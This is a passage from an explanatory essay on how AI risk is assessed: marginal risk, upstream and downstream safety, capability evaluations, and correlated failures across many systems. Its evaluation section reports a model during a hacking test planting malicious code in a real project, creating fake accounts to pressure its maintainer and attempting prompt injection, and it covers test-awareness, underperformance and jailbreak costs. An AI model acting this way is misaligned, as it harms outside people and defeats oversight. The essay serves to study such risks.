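Suppose a model knows equally little about everyone who sends it a request, and one request in 10,000 is malicious. If a phishing email causes $1,000 of harm and a marketing email is worth $1, answering does an average of 10 cents of harm and about $1 of good, so the model should answer. If a question about a pathogen could add $100 million of expected harm and a legitimate answer is worth $1,000, answering does an average of $10,000 of harm and about $1,000 of good, so the model should refuse.

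Narayanan and Kapoor reason in much the same way about intimate images. They first listed images made without the subject's consent as an exception to their rule, then corrected this because a model cannot detect whether the person consented. But they accept that blocking all nudes is a reasonable trade-off, unlike blocking all emails.

*H* should also include only the harm that would not have happened anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor call this the marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond that of existing models and other technology. In 2024 they judged that openly released models added little risk by helping people find software flaws, but substantial risk by helping them make intimate images without consent. They would need to reassess the risk from finding software flaws for the hacking agents of 2026.

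### When safety is a model property

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or deployment. He argued that finding the best place takes skill, and that blanket statements excluding one or the other do not help. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor also want models to refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used, and they do not think that training models to refuse is useless.

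An experiment reported by the University of Oxford (2025) supports O'Keefe. Researchers removed material about biological threats from a model's training text, then tried to restore the knowledge by training the model on up to 25,000 papers about subjects such as virology and bioweapons. The filtered model resisted this more than ten times as well as models with earlier protections. The protection stays in the model when someone downloads it, whereas a downloader can leave out filters that sit around the model. But the filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt, for example through a search tool, so someone could build an unsafe system on a fairly safe model.

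A company that runs its own model can also get some of the missing context. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes checking who users are or where they work. A virologist at a known laboratory could then get an answer that an anonymous user could not. Such credentials are harder to fake than a claim typed into a chat, but checking them does nothing about a model that runs on somebody's own computer.

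Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right about phishing, cheating on homework and misleading summaries of real news, where harmful requests look like legitimate ones and refusing them all would block a lot of legitimate use. O'Keefe is right about material that is harmful in anyone's hands, rare kinds of help that could kill many people, and models with published weights. For many other harms, combining defenses makes sense. *Position* (2026) groups defenses into controls on the training data, changes to the model itself and guardrails around it, and argues that each has typical ways of failing when used alone.

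Neither essay is mainly about misalignment, which raises a different problem. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies on a user who hides the purpose of a request, but the Hugging Face attack had no such user. The attack resulted partly from the model's training and partly from the setup around it, so someone assessing the danger would have needed to examine both.

### Upstream and downstream safety

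Engineers assessed dangerous machines in the settings where they were used long before LLMs existed. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this downstream safety. AI developers mostly work on upstream safety, testing a general-purpose model's abilities without reference to any particular application. The researchers illustrate the difference with a humanoid robot. In a care home, it might bump into frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers would limit how hard it can push. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably the maintenance staff, who need a reliable way to switch off its autonomy before they go near it.

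A downstream engineer starts with a hazard, such as a medical pump that delivers the wrong dose. The engineer traces its possible causes to basic faults, such as a sticking valve, and adds backups so that no single fault can harm the patient. An upstream tester starts with an ability, such as skill at hacking, and asks how dangerous it could become.

The same failure rate can look very different under the two approaches. McDermid and colleagues say that a downstream engineer might aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million operations, while jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what it was trained to refuse) may succeed in tens of percent of upstream tests. How bad that is depends on the application, and a jailbroken model that suggests dinner recipes, for example, may do no harm.

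McDermid and colleagues doubt that certifying a component once for every use works well, even for simple parts. An electric motor for cars might drive one wheel or a whole axle, and a manufacturer that tests it without knowing the car's design has to consider every arrangement. An LLM has far more possible uses. McDermid and colleagues suggest that upstream testers should instead tell downstream engineers what to look for. For example, AI often does worse in conditions unlike its training data, so engineers taking a self-driving car from France to Germany should check whether the road signs differ in meaning or size.

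*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) makes a stronger criticism of upstream work. It follows the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who holds that safety belongs to a whole system, including the people who use it, and not to any one component. It argues that developers' safety frameworks mostly enforce a boundary around the model, which is security rather than safety. Restricting a model's access to dangerous tools can reduce real risks, but a company might follow its framework fully and still deploy something unsafe.

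Yet downstream engineers need a known application and a list of hazards, and a general-purpose agent has neither. No engineer assessing an online coding exercise would have listed an attack on Hugging Face as a hazard, though upstream tests of hacking and persistence might at least have suggested the possibility.

### Capabilities as sources of risk

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) draw on a workshop with 22 experts to connect what a system can do with the harm that results. They treat capabilities as sources of risk, not as risks in themselves. A capability does damage only in combination with somebody's actions, a target and weak defenses, so they assess whole AI systems, including their tools and interfaces, rather than models alone. A benchmark can show that a capability exists, but not how likely anyone is to use it or how much harm would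 follow.

One method of estimating risk multiplies how often people attempt an attack, how likely each attempt is to succeed and how much damage a successful attack does. Suppose 100 criminals each send 1,000 phishing emails a year, one email in 1,000 succeeds, and each success costs the victim $2,000. The annual loss is 100 × 1,000 × 0.001 × $2,000, or $200,000. An LLM might let each criminal send ten times as many emails and make each one twice as likely to work, which would raise the loss twentyfold to $4 million. If email providers then block 95% of the messages, the loss returns to $200,000, although the model is as capable as before.

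The calculation assumes that the criminals do not change their emails to get past the filter. Jackson and colleagues warn that most current risk models treat such quantities as independent, which is rarely justified. With ten quantities, there are 45 pairs that might be related.

This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for downstream defenses, at least against phishing, where an email provider can see what gets through and improve the filter. Such defenses help less against a capable agent with aims of its own, which supplies the intention as well as the skill and may try to get past them. Jackson and colleagues include systems that deliberately evade safeguards among the cases that tests of isolated capabilities miss.

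### Slow adoption and the sepsis tool

Assessing every deployment takes time, but in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there will be enough, because organizations are slow to use AI where mistakes could have serious consequences. They had earlier examined about 50 applications in which organizations use machine learning to predict how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, since a complicated model is harder to test for every situation that might arise, and regulation often reinforces this caution. They expect AI to spread through such fields over decades, which would let people assess one application before the next arrives.

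They give a hospital tool as an example of what goes wrong. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, whose record-keeping software serves 54% of American patients, added a tool to warn doctors which patients were at risk of sepsis. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it at their own hospital. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, the tool missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis and raised alerts for thousands who did not. Epic objected that the researchers had not adjusted the tool to their patients and had defined sepsis differently.

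A later Michigan study of 77,582 hospital stays measured how often the tool gave a higher risk score to a stay with sepsis than to one without. It did so 62% of the time when the researchers included predictions made until the patient met the definition of sepsis. When they counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the figure fell to 47%, below the 50% expected by chance. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) suggests that the tool may have appeared successful because its scores reflected the tests and treatments doctors ordered when they already suspected sepsis.

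These studies give good reason to assess AI where people use it, since the tool had looked accurate in Epic's own tests. But they give little support to the claim that concern for safety slows adoption. Hospitals installed the tool before anyone outside Epic had published a test of it, and Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, reports that Epic paid some hospitals up to $1 million to adopt it. Slow adoption was supposed to leave time for assessment, but it did not ensure that anyone used that time to assess the tool.

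Other sepsis tools may be much better. Fortune (2024) reported that the death rate from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points at two San Diego hospital sites after they introduced a different system, saving about 60 lives a year. The study was not randomized, and staff who look harder for sepsis may find milder cases, which lowers the death rate. Still, a regulator who judged "AI for sepsis" as one thing would have been wrong about at least one of the two systems.

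### The boldest adopters

The AI Futures Project replied that Narayanan and Kapoor were looking at the most cautious organizations, but that the most aggressive ones will set the pace of adoption. A hospital has to hold meetings, sign contracts and train staff before it installs a sepsis tool, but a doctor can open a chatbot in seconds without asking anyone. The project cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and said lawyers' use of AI had risen from 19% to 79% in a year.

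Narayanan and Kapoor answered in a September 2025 guide in AI as Normal Technology that such figures mix risky uses with mundane ones. Many doctors use AI to transcribe their notes, but in the American Medical Association's survey, only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor consider even that use reasonable, because an unreliable program can still catch mistakes, and a doctor who leaves the decision to it can still face a malpractice suit. The 76% and the 12% come from different surveys with different questions, so neither disproves the other. But the doctors' answers show why it matters to consider how people use AI as well as how many use it.

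The slow-adoption argument has a larger gap, which Kapoor and Narayanan themselves pointed out in May 2026. An attacker can cause harm without waiting for an organization to adopt the technology. A hospital may need years to approve an LLM, but someone who wants to steal the hospital's records can use the same LLM on the day it comes out. Against attackers, Kapoor and Narayanan rely on resilience, and on whether a new ability helps defenders as much as attackers.

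The AI Futures Project also argues that most adopters of AI hardly matter to its forecast. It expects laboratories, governments and armed forces to matter most, especially the laboratories, which are lightly regulated, expert at using AI and eager to use it to build better AI. If they succeed, caution in hospitals would not slow them.

### Adoption in 2026

The 2026 figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the economy as a whole. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by September, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Yet the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (November 2026) that output per hour grew by 2.1% in a year, at the low end of the range for the previous two years. This is only rough evidence, because many things affect productivity, but it fits their distinction between having access to AI and reorganizing work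 around it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they cited a similar gap from August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI but it accounted for at most 3.5% of work hours.

The AI Futures Project has the stronger argument about what is happening inside the laboratories. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

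People in the industry disagree about where this leads. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that he had reluctantly come to believe that AI research will be automated from end to end. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reported in May that people were still involved but design cycles were getting shorter. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert denies that this will produce a sudden takeoff. OpenAI's figures are compatible with all three views, since agents that fail at three-quarters of one essential kind of task still leave people much to do.

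Narayanan and Kapoor also answer that better technical design cannot remove limits outside the technology, such as laws and the time people take to change how they work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, repeated in November that human and organizational change will hold back society's transformation more than AI's abilities will. But in July Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, had said that their framework holds unless and until the trend breaks, for instance through recursive self-improvement. Such a break would start in AI laboratories, so evidence from hospitals and law firms can't rule it out.

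Even without such a break, what happens inside the laboratories is a problem for the 2025 guide's claim that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. The Hugging Face attack came out of OpenAI's training and tests. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving agents tools and a route to the internet is already a deployment, even if the company has no customers yet. That definition is sensible, but it means some of the riskiest deployments begin before a product exists, when no hospital committee can delay them and no outside buyer can ask for a test.

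## What testing one system can show about its danger

When a company first runs a new AI system internally, only its staff and the outsiders they let in can examine it. Their main tool is the dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a system can do things that would help cause serious harm. Judging systems case by case depends heavily on these tests.

### From a threat to a decision

An evaluation usually has five steps:

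1. The evaluators choose a threat, such as a criminal with little training using the model to break into a hospital's network.
2. They divide the threat into tasks that the model can attempt in a closed environment, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software and then writing code that exploits it.
3. They bring out the model's best performance by giving it good instructions, suitable tools and plenty of time, and often by turning off its refusals.
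4. They compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards.
5. If the model has reached the threshold, or comes too close for anyone to be sure, the developer adds safeguards or delays the release.

The number of attempts a tester allows can change the result. Suppose a model solves a hacking exercise in 10% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A tester who allows ten tries would therefore report a much higher success rate than one who allows a single try, and a real attacker can usually try more than once. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists the details that define a test, including the exact version of the system, its tools, prompts and computing budget,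 and the baseline for its score.

Anthropic makes these decisions under its Responsible Scaling Policy. In April 2026 it assessed Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) starts with the threat that an AI with wide access inside an organization tampers with the organization's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. It then covers how people use the model, how earlier models behaved and what happened in training, before turning to the abilities the threat would require, such as keeping secrets and acting carefully and decisively. A model without those abilities could hardly carry out the threat, whatever its aims.

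Comparing a model with a threshold is harder when no exercise can measure the ability directly. One of Anthropic's thresholds serves as an early warning that AI is automating AI research, and no benchmark can reproduce the work of a whole laboratory. In August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models, examined how Anthropic applied this threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR (2026) had been harsher in May about Anthropic's February report, which used a survey about the model. It objected to the survey's sample size and questions, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Some comparisons with thresholds therefore depend on expert judgment.

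### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability is what a system can do when someone instructs it to and equips it properly. A propensity is what it tends to do when it has a choice. For example, a locksmith has the capability to open most front doors on a street, but very little propensity to do so uninvited.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research body within the British government, tests both capabilities and propensities. It calls propensity the "significantly harder scientific problem". Testers can measure a capability by telling the model to do its best, but to measure a propensity they have to give the model an opportunity to misbehave without suggesting that it should. In one of its tests, UK AISI gives a model tasks in safety research and checks whether it sabotages them. In another, the model starts partway through an attempt at sabotage, and the testers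 check whether it continues.

Developers report both kinds of result in a system card, a published account of a model's abilities and safety tests. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged the model's behavior "roughly comparable to Opus 4.8", an earlier model. Mythos 5 also had the best result yet on an outside benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI will read. The benchmark tests only how well a model resists such attacks, and in July Mythos 5 tried to launch one itself.

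### The Mythos 5 incident

UK AISI was testing how well several models could hack by having each agent try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It gave the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and it ran Mythos 5 without the model's usual safeguards against hacking. In 10 of the 122 runs, UK AISI found that an agent had acted against real people or organizations outside the exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

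In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people will install. It submitted the code to a real project and created several fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. It also tried a prompt injection against other AI coding assistants. The maintainer rejected the code and the run timed out, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026). UK AISI reported no real-world harm in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

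To find out why the model had done this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the run with simulated tools that could not reach the internet (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). A long run exceeds what an LLM can take in at once, so the software periodically replaces the history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it questions.

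After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. This result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models.

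An outright prohibition usually stopped Mythos 5, even though learning who would be hurt had not. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued the attack in only 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues find those three worrying, and an agent that sometimes ignores such a warning is certainly unsafe to leave alone, but the other 22 runs show that the model could stop. In Anthropic's own replays, evidence about the targets also made little difference. Tech Times UK reports that Mythos 5 stopped of its own accord in 2% of continuations from the middle or later stages of the attack, and in 5% of replays with added evidence that the targets were real.

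The model also gave poor reasons for believing the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, which many human programmers keep. Another was that the date was 2026. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found supported the conclusion that would let the task continue, a pattern they call "motivated reasoning". They suspect training rewarded finishing tasks too heavily, but they had no access to the training records. They also cannot tell whether the bad reasoning caused the attack or only accompanied it.

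### Eight models in the same hundred scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each exercise had a permitted target, and the researchers recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to a different target.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
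| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

These results are a good argument for testing systems individually. All eight are general-purpose LLMs, and the researchers turned off the hacking filters for all of them, yet Mythos 5 attacked about 180 times as often as its successor. The average of the eight rates is about 14%, which describes none of the models well. The rate fell across Anthropic's latest releases but rose across OpenAI's, so newer models are not safer as a general rule.

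A model's reasons for not attacking matter as much as how often it attacks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both had attack rates of zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it met or expected a practical obstacle. A more skilled model with the same tendencies might get past the obstacle, and OpenAI's next two models in the table did attack. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because the attack was out of bounds, which should be a more durable reason if the model's account of it is accurate.

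The study also shows how much an assessment can miss. Anthropic had found Mythos 5 roughly comparable to Opus 4.8, but the Institute measured attack rates of 60% for Mythos 5 and 8% for Opus 4.8. The real gap may be smaller, because Opus 4.8's reasoning reached the length limit in 153 of its 200 runs, and it might have attacked more often had it been able to continue. The tendency was not completely new to Anthropic, which said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that earlier system cards had described both alignment problems behind that summer's incidents. Finding a tendency in a test seems easier than predicting how strongly it will appear in a different setting.

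Opus 5 ran the simulated exercises and classified what the models did, but it was also one of the eight models being tested. Carro and colleagues advise against using a model to judge itself or related models, because LLMs tend to favor their own output. The bias is probably small here, since whether an agent sent malicious code is a more factual question than whether an essay is good. Still, a second judge from another company would have been a useful check.

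### Why newer Claude models attacked less

Anthropic had found a similar improvement in September, when it replicated other incidents from its own hacking tests. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 caused harm much less often than the earlier models, though Anthropic warned against generalizing from simulations. The newer models might have better aims or be better at noticing tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the Institute disagree about which explanation is right.

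The Institute has grounds for its doubts. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse when it doesn't suspect one. The possibility of an alignment test came up in Mythos 5's written reasoning in only 2% of runs, but it came up much more often with the newer Claude models.

As a rough calculation, suppose a model never attacks when it recognizes a test, and otherwise attacks in about 61% of runs, as Mythos 5 did when it didn't suspect a test. If the model recognized 90% of tests, it would still attack in about 6% of runs. To attack in only 0.3%, as Mythos 5.1 did, it would have to recognize 99.5% of them. So unless Mythos 5.1 recognized almost every test, something else probably improved too. It may have recognized that many, because a model can suspect a test without writing that down. The calculation also can't show whether anything besides recognition improved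 in Opus 5.5, which never attacked.

GPT-6 Astra's attack rate of 32%, by contrast, may be too high. In 89% of its runs, it correctly stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, so it might have attacked more readily than it would on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still count the attacks against it, because they broke the rules of the exercise even if everything was simulated. They also advise evaluators not to excuse a model for saying that it is in a simulation, since models say this about the real world too. Mythos 5 did so in July, and OpenAI reported such reasoning in 0.76% of its internal traffic.

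### What a passed test leaves open

Even a model that cannot recognize tests could pass one by luck. Opus 5.5 attacked in none of its 300 runs. If its true attack rate in these scenarios were 1%, the chance of seeing no attacks would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a rate above 1% is unlikely. At a true rate of one in a thousand, that chance would be about 74%, yet a company that ran the agent a million times in similar conditions could expect a thousand attacks. The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest, because the runs repeated 100 scenarios three times each, and every scenario concerned hacking.

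Failing to find an ability does not prove it is absent either. The testers may have chosen the wrong prompts or stopped too soon, as may have happened in the Opus 4.8 runs. Someone else may later supply a better tool. A model that recognizes a capability test could also perform below its ability and so look safer than it is.

Testers also have little time. Anthropic spent 24 hours on about a dozen kinds of alignment test before letting its staff use Mythos Preview as an agent. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the part of the model's system card that covers these tests, they found no sign of coherent misaligned goals but missed the most concerning behavior, which appeared only later, when staff were using the model. The company's monitoring caught it then, so monitoring can make up for some of what testing misses, but only after the system is in use.

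*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported in December that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, and that a model's visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what it will do.

### Improve the tests or stop relying on them

People who favor case-by-case assessment conclude from this that evaluators need better tests, and evaluators have been building them. The Institute paused its riskiest hacking evaluations after the July incident. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the Institute had tightened internet access, begun monitoring runs in real time and changed how it designs the exercises, and was resuming most of the work.

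Developers can also search their records for misconduct that nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged for signs of internet access. It found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring, but the result's reliability depends on how well Claude can recognize misconduct by other Claude models.

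Supporters of the aggregate framing draw a different conclusion:

1. Clearing a system by testing it assumes that it will behave in use as it did in the tests.
2. A system that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in each.
3. Systems get better at telling them apart as they become more capable.
4. Therefore nobody can clear the most capable systems by testing them one at a time.

The study gives some support to the second and third claims. Newer Claude models suspected alignment tests more often, and each newer OpenAI model more often said its surroundings were simulated. The conclusion also resembles Carlsmith's warning about an agent that behaves well until it has a better chance of succeeding. If the argument is right, better tests may not be enough, because the systems being tested will improve too. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*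 (2026) acknowledges that AI progress has already outpaced several practices for managing its risks.

But the argument shows only that a pass is weak evidence of safety. A failure can still be strong evidence of danger, as it was for Mythos 5, and a developer who learns of one can retrain the model or withhold it. An operator can also rely less on trusting the model by limiting what the whole system can do. An agent with no route to the internet cannot attack a stranger's software project, however it behaved in testing. The Institute now says that its test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. Such limits suit an agent that needs only a few files, but they are much less helpful for one that customers buy because it can use their email, browser and bank account.

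The argument also applies mainly to capable general-purpose agents, because a system like a chess engine cannot tell whether it is being tested. Even for those agents, it does not establish a danger of extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step toward catastrophe does not automatically support the steps after it. The harm would have to spread, people would have to fail to stop it, and humanity would have to be unable to recover. In July, one maintainer's refusal was enough to stop the attack. The difficulty of showing that such agents are safe is still a good reason to restrict their access and keep monitoring them.

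### Outside evaluators

Until recently, most of the evidence about an unreleased system came from the company that hoped to sell it. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff much the same access as employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions. It says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. METR publishes its own findings. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto publication. The company's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

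METR's first major report under the Anthropic arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November and assessed how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. METR said that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

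Readers of that report have to trust METR's judgment about evidence they cannot see. They have some reason to, since METR has publicly criticized Anthropic's conclusions. Relying on METR is also a large improvement on trusting Anthropic alone. But if two evaluators saw the same hidden evidence and disagreed, outsiders could not tell who was right.

METR (2025) set out a plan to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company as a whole, and then to combine those assessments into one for the industry. It began with a pilot in early 2026. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) covers the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR stated that, beyond what the report notes, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions. Under this plan, tests of individual models inform an assessment of the industry, which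 can also consider dangers that no single model's test would reveal, such as those that appear only when many systems interact.

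## How risk adds up across many systems

Suppose companies are running 1,000 AI systems, each with a 0.01% chance of causing a certain disaster in a given year. An inspector who assessed any one of them would probably approve it. If the systems fail independently, so that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance of at least one disaster that year is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

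If the systems instead all run on one model and can fail only together, because of a single flaw in that model, the chance of a disaster stays at 0.01% however many systems there are.

Most real collections of systems are probably in between. In a common-cause failure, many systems fail together because they share a model, a flaw or a pressure, such as a rush to release products. In the last row of the table, each system has its own 0.01% risk, and there is also a 1% chance each year that a shared flaw makes all of them cause the disaster.

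| How the systems fail | Yearly risk with all 1,000 in use | With one withdrawn | With 500 withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 9.52% | 9.51% | 4.88% |
| Only together | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Independently, plus a 1% common cause | 10.42% | 10.41% | 5.83% |

In the first case, each withdrawal removes a tiny risk, so inspectors who judge every system separately can roughly halve the total risk by withdrawing half the systems. In the second case, withdrawing 999 systems would not reduce the risk, because the last one would still have the flaw.

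In the third case, an inspector who knew about the shared flaw would put the risk from any single system at about 1.01%. But withdrawing that system would lower the total risk by only about 0.01 percentage points, because the other 999 still have the flaw. Testing one system might reveal the flaw, but it has to be repaired in all of them. That would lower the total risk by 0.9 points, as much as withdrawing about 100 systems.

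Shared causes matter more as individual systems improve. If each system's own risk fell tenfold, to 0.001%, the total risk would be about 2%, and the shared flaw would account for half of it.

In these examples, every system has the same risk. If instead 999 independent systems each have a risk of 0.001% and one more has a risk of 5%, withdrawing the high-risk system cuts the total risk from 5.9% to 1%. Case-by-case assessment works best in cases like this, provided that the inspector can recognize the high-risk system.

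Nobody knows such small probabilities for real AI systems. Showing with 95% confidence that a system's yearly risk is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 years of operation without a disaster. Watching 30,000 copies for one year is a poor substitute because copies share flaws.

### Disasters that need many failures

The systems that fail together look safer only because the example measures the chance that at least one system fails. Some disasters need many failures. Suppose a national blackout happens only if ten of the 1,000 systems fail in the same year. The chance of a blackout is less than one in a quadrillion if the systems fail independently, but 0.01% if they fail only together.

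Safeguards work the same way. Three independent filters that each miss 1% of attacks would together miss one in a million. If all three run on the same model and have the same blind spot, they would together still miss 1%.

Critics of the aggregate framing can fairly object that the 9.5% figure assumes the systems fail independently. If systems tend to fail together, that assumption overstates the chance of at least one failure but can vastly understate the chance of many. A first disaster would also change the odds, because people would probably repair or withdraw similar systems.

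Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failures could become correlated if essential institutions depend on the same models, infrastructure or ways of making decisions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also not independent of one another, since OpenAI had trained them in similar ways and they read the same message board.

An experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows how much a shared input can matter. Each of nine agents could send a request to service A, send one to service B, or wait. The group completed all eight available jobs if at least six requests went to A and at least two to B, so it would fall short if all nine agents made the same choice.

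The researchers gave all the agents in a group the same number or gave each agent a different one. With two of the models, Sol and Gemini, the agents received the same numbers overall and chose each service at nearly the same rate in both versions, so examining their choices one at a time would have shown almost no difference. The group results still differed markedly, with smaller losses when the agents in a group had different numbers.

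### The weakest safeguard

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, compared the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the group's estimates of how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reusable way of getting each model to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A method counted as reusable if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

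FAR.AI found no such method for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. Finding one cost less than $300 each for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, and $58 was enough to cover every field for Grok 4.5.

A gap of more than a hundredfold is a strong argument for judging models separately. But an attacker can choose which model to use. If *c*₁ to *c*ₙ are the costs of defeating the safeguards of *n* equally useful models, the attacker's cost is the lowest of them:

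attacker's cost = min(*c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₙ)

Suppose three AI models each cost $14,000 to attack and a fourth costs $58. Doubling the cost of attacking one of the stronger models would still let an attacker use the fourth for $58, while raising the fourth's cost to $290 would make the cheapest attack five times as expensive. A careful company can therefore do little on its own to protect the public from someone willing to try a competitor's model.

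The formula is too simple in some ways. The easiest model to misuse may also be the least helpful to an attacker. FAR.AI measured the strength of safeguards, not the damage the answers could do. An attacker who tries several models also has more chances of getting caught. The dollar figures are for a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's own tools, so an expert might pay less.

FAR.AI also proposes a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which lists attacks that every leading model should withstand and relies only on defenses that some developers already use. Governments could require models to meet the standard before public agencies buy them. Such a rule would treat weak safeguards as a shared problem, but officials would still enforce it by testing one model at a time. It would do little about models that people have already downloaded.

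Variety among models makes it less likely that they will all fail together, but it also gives an attacker more chances to find a weak one.

### When agents work together

The calculations above also assume that a system's risk doesn't depend on what the systems around it do. Two studies from late 2026 suggest that this assumption is often wrong for agents.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine that ran on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

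Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, so no program could meet both goals. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would favor.

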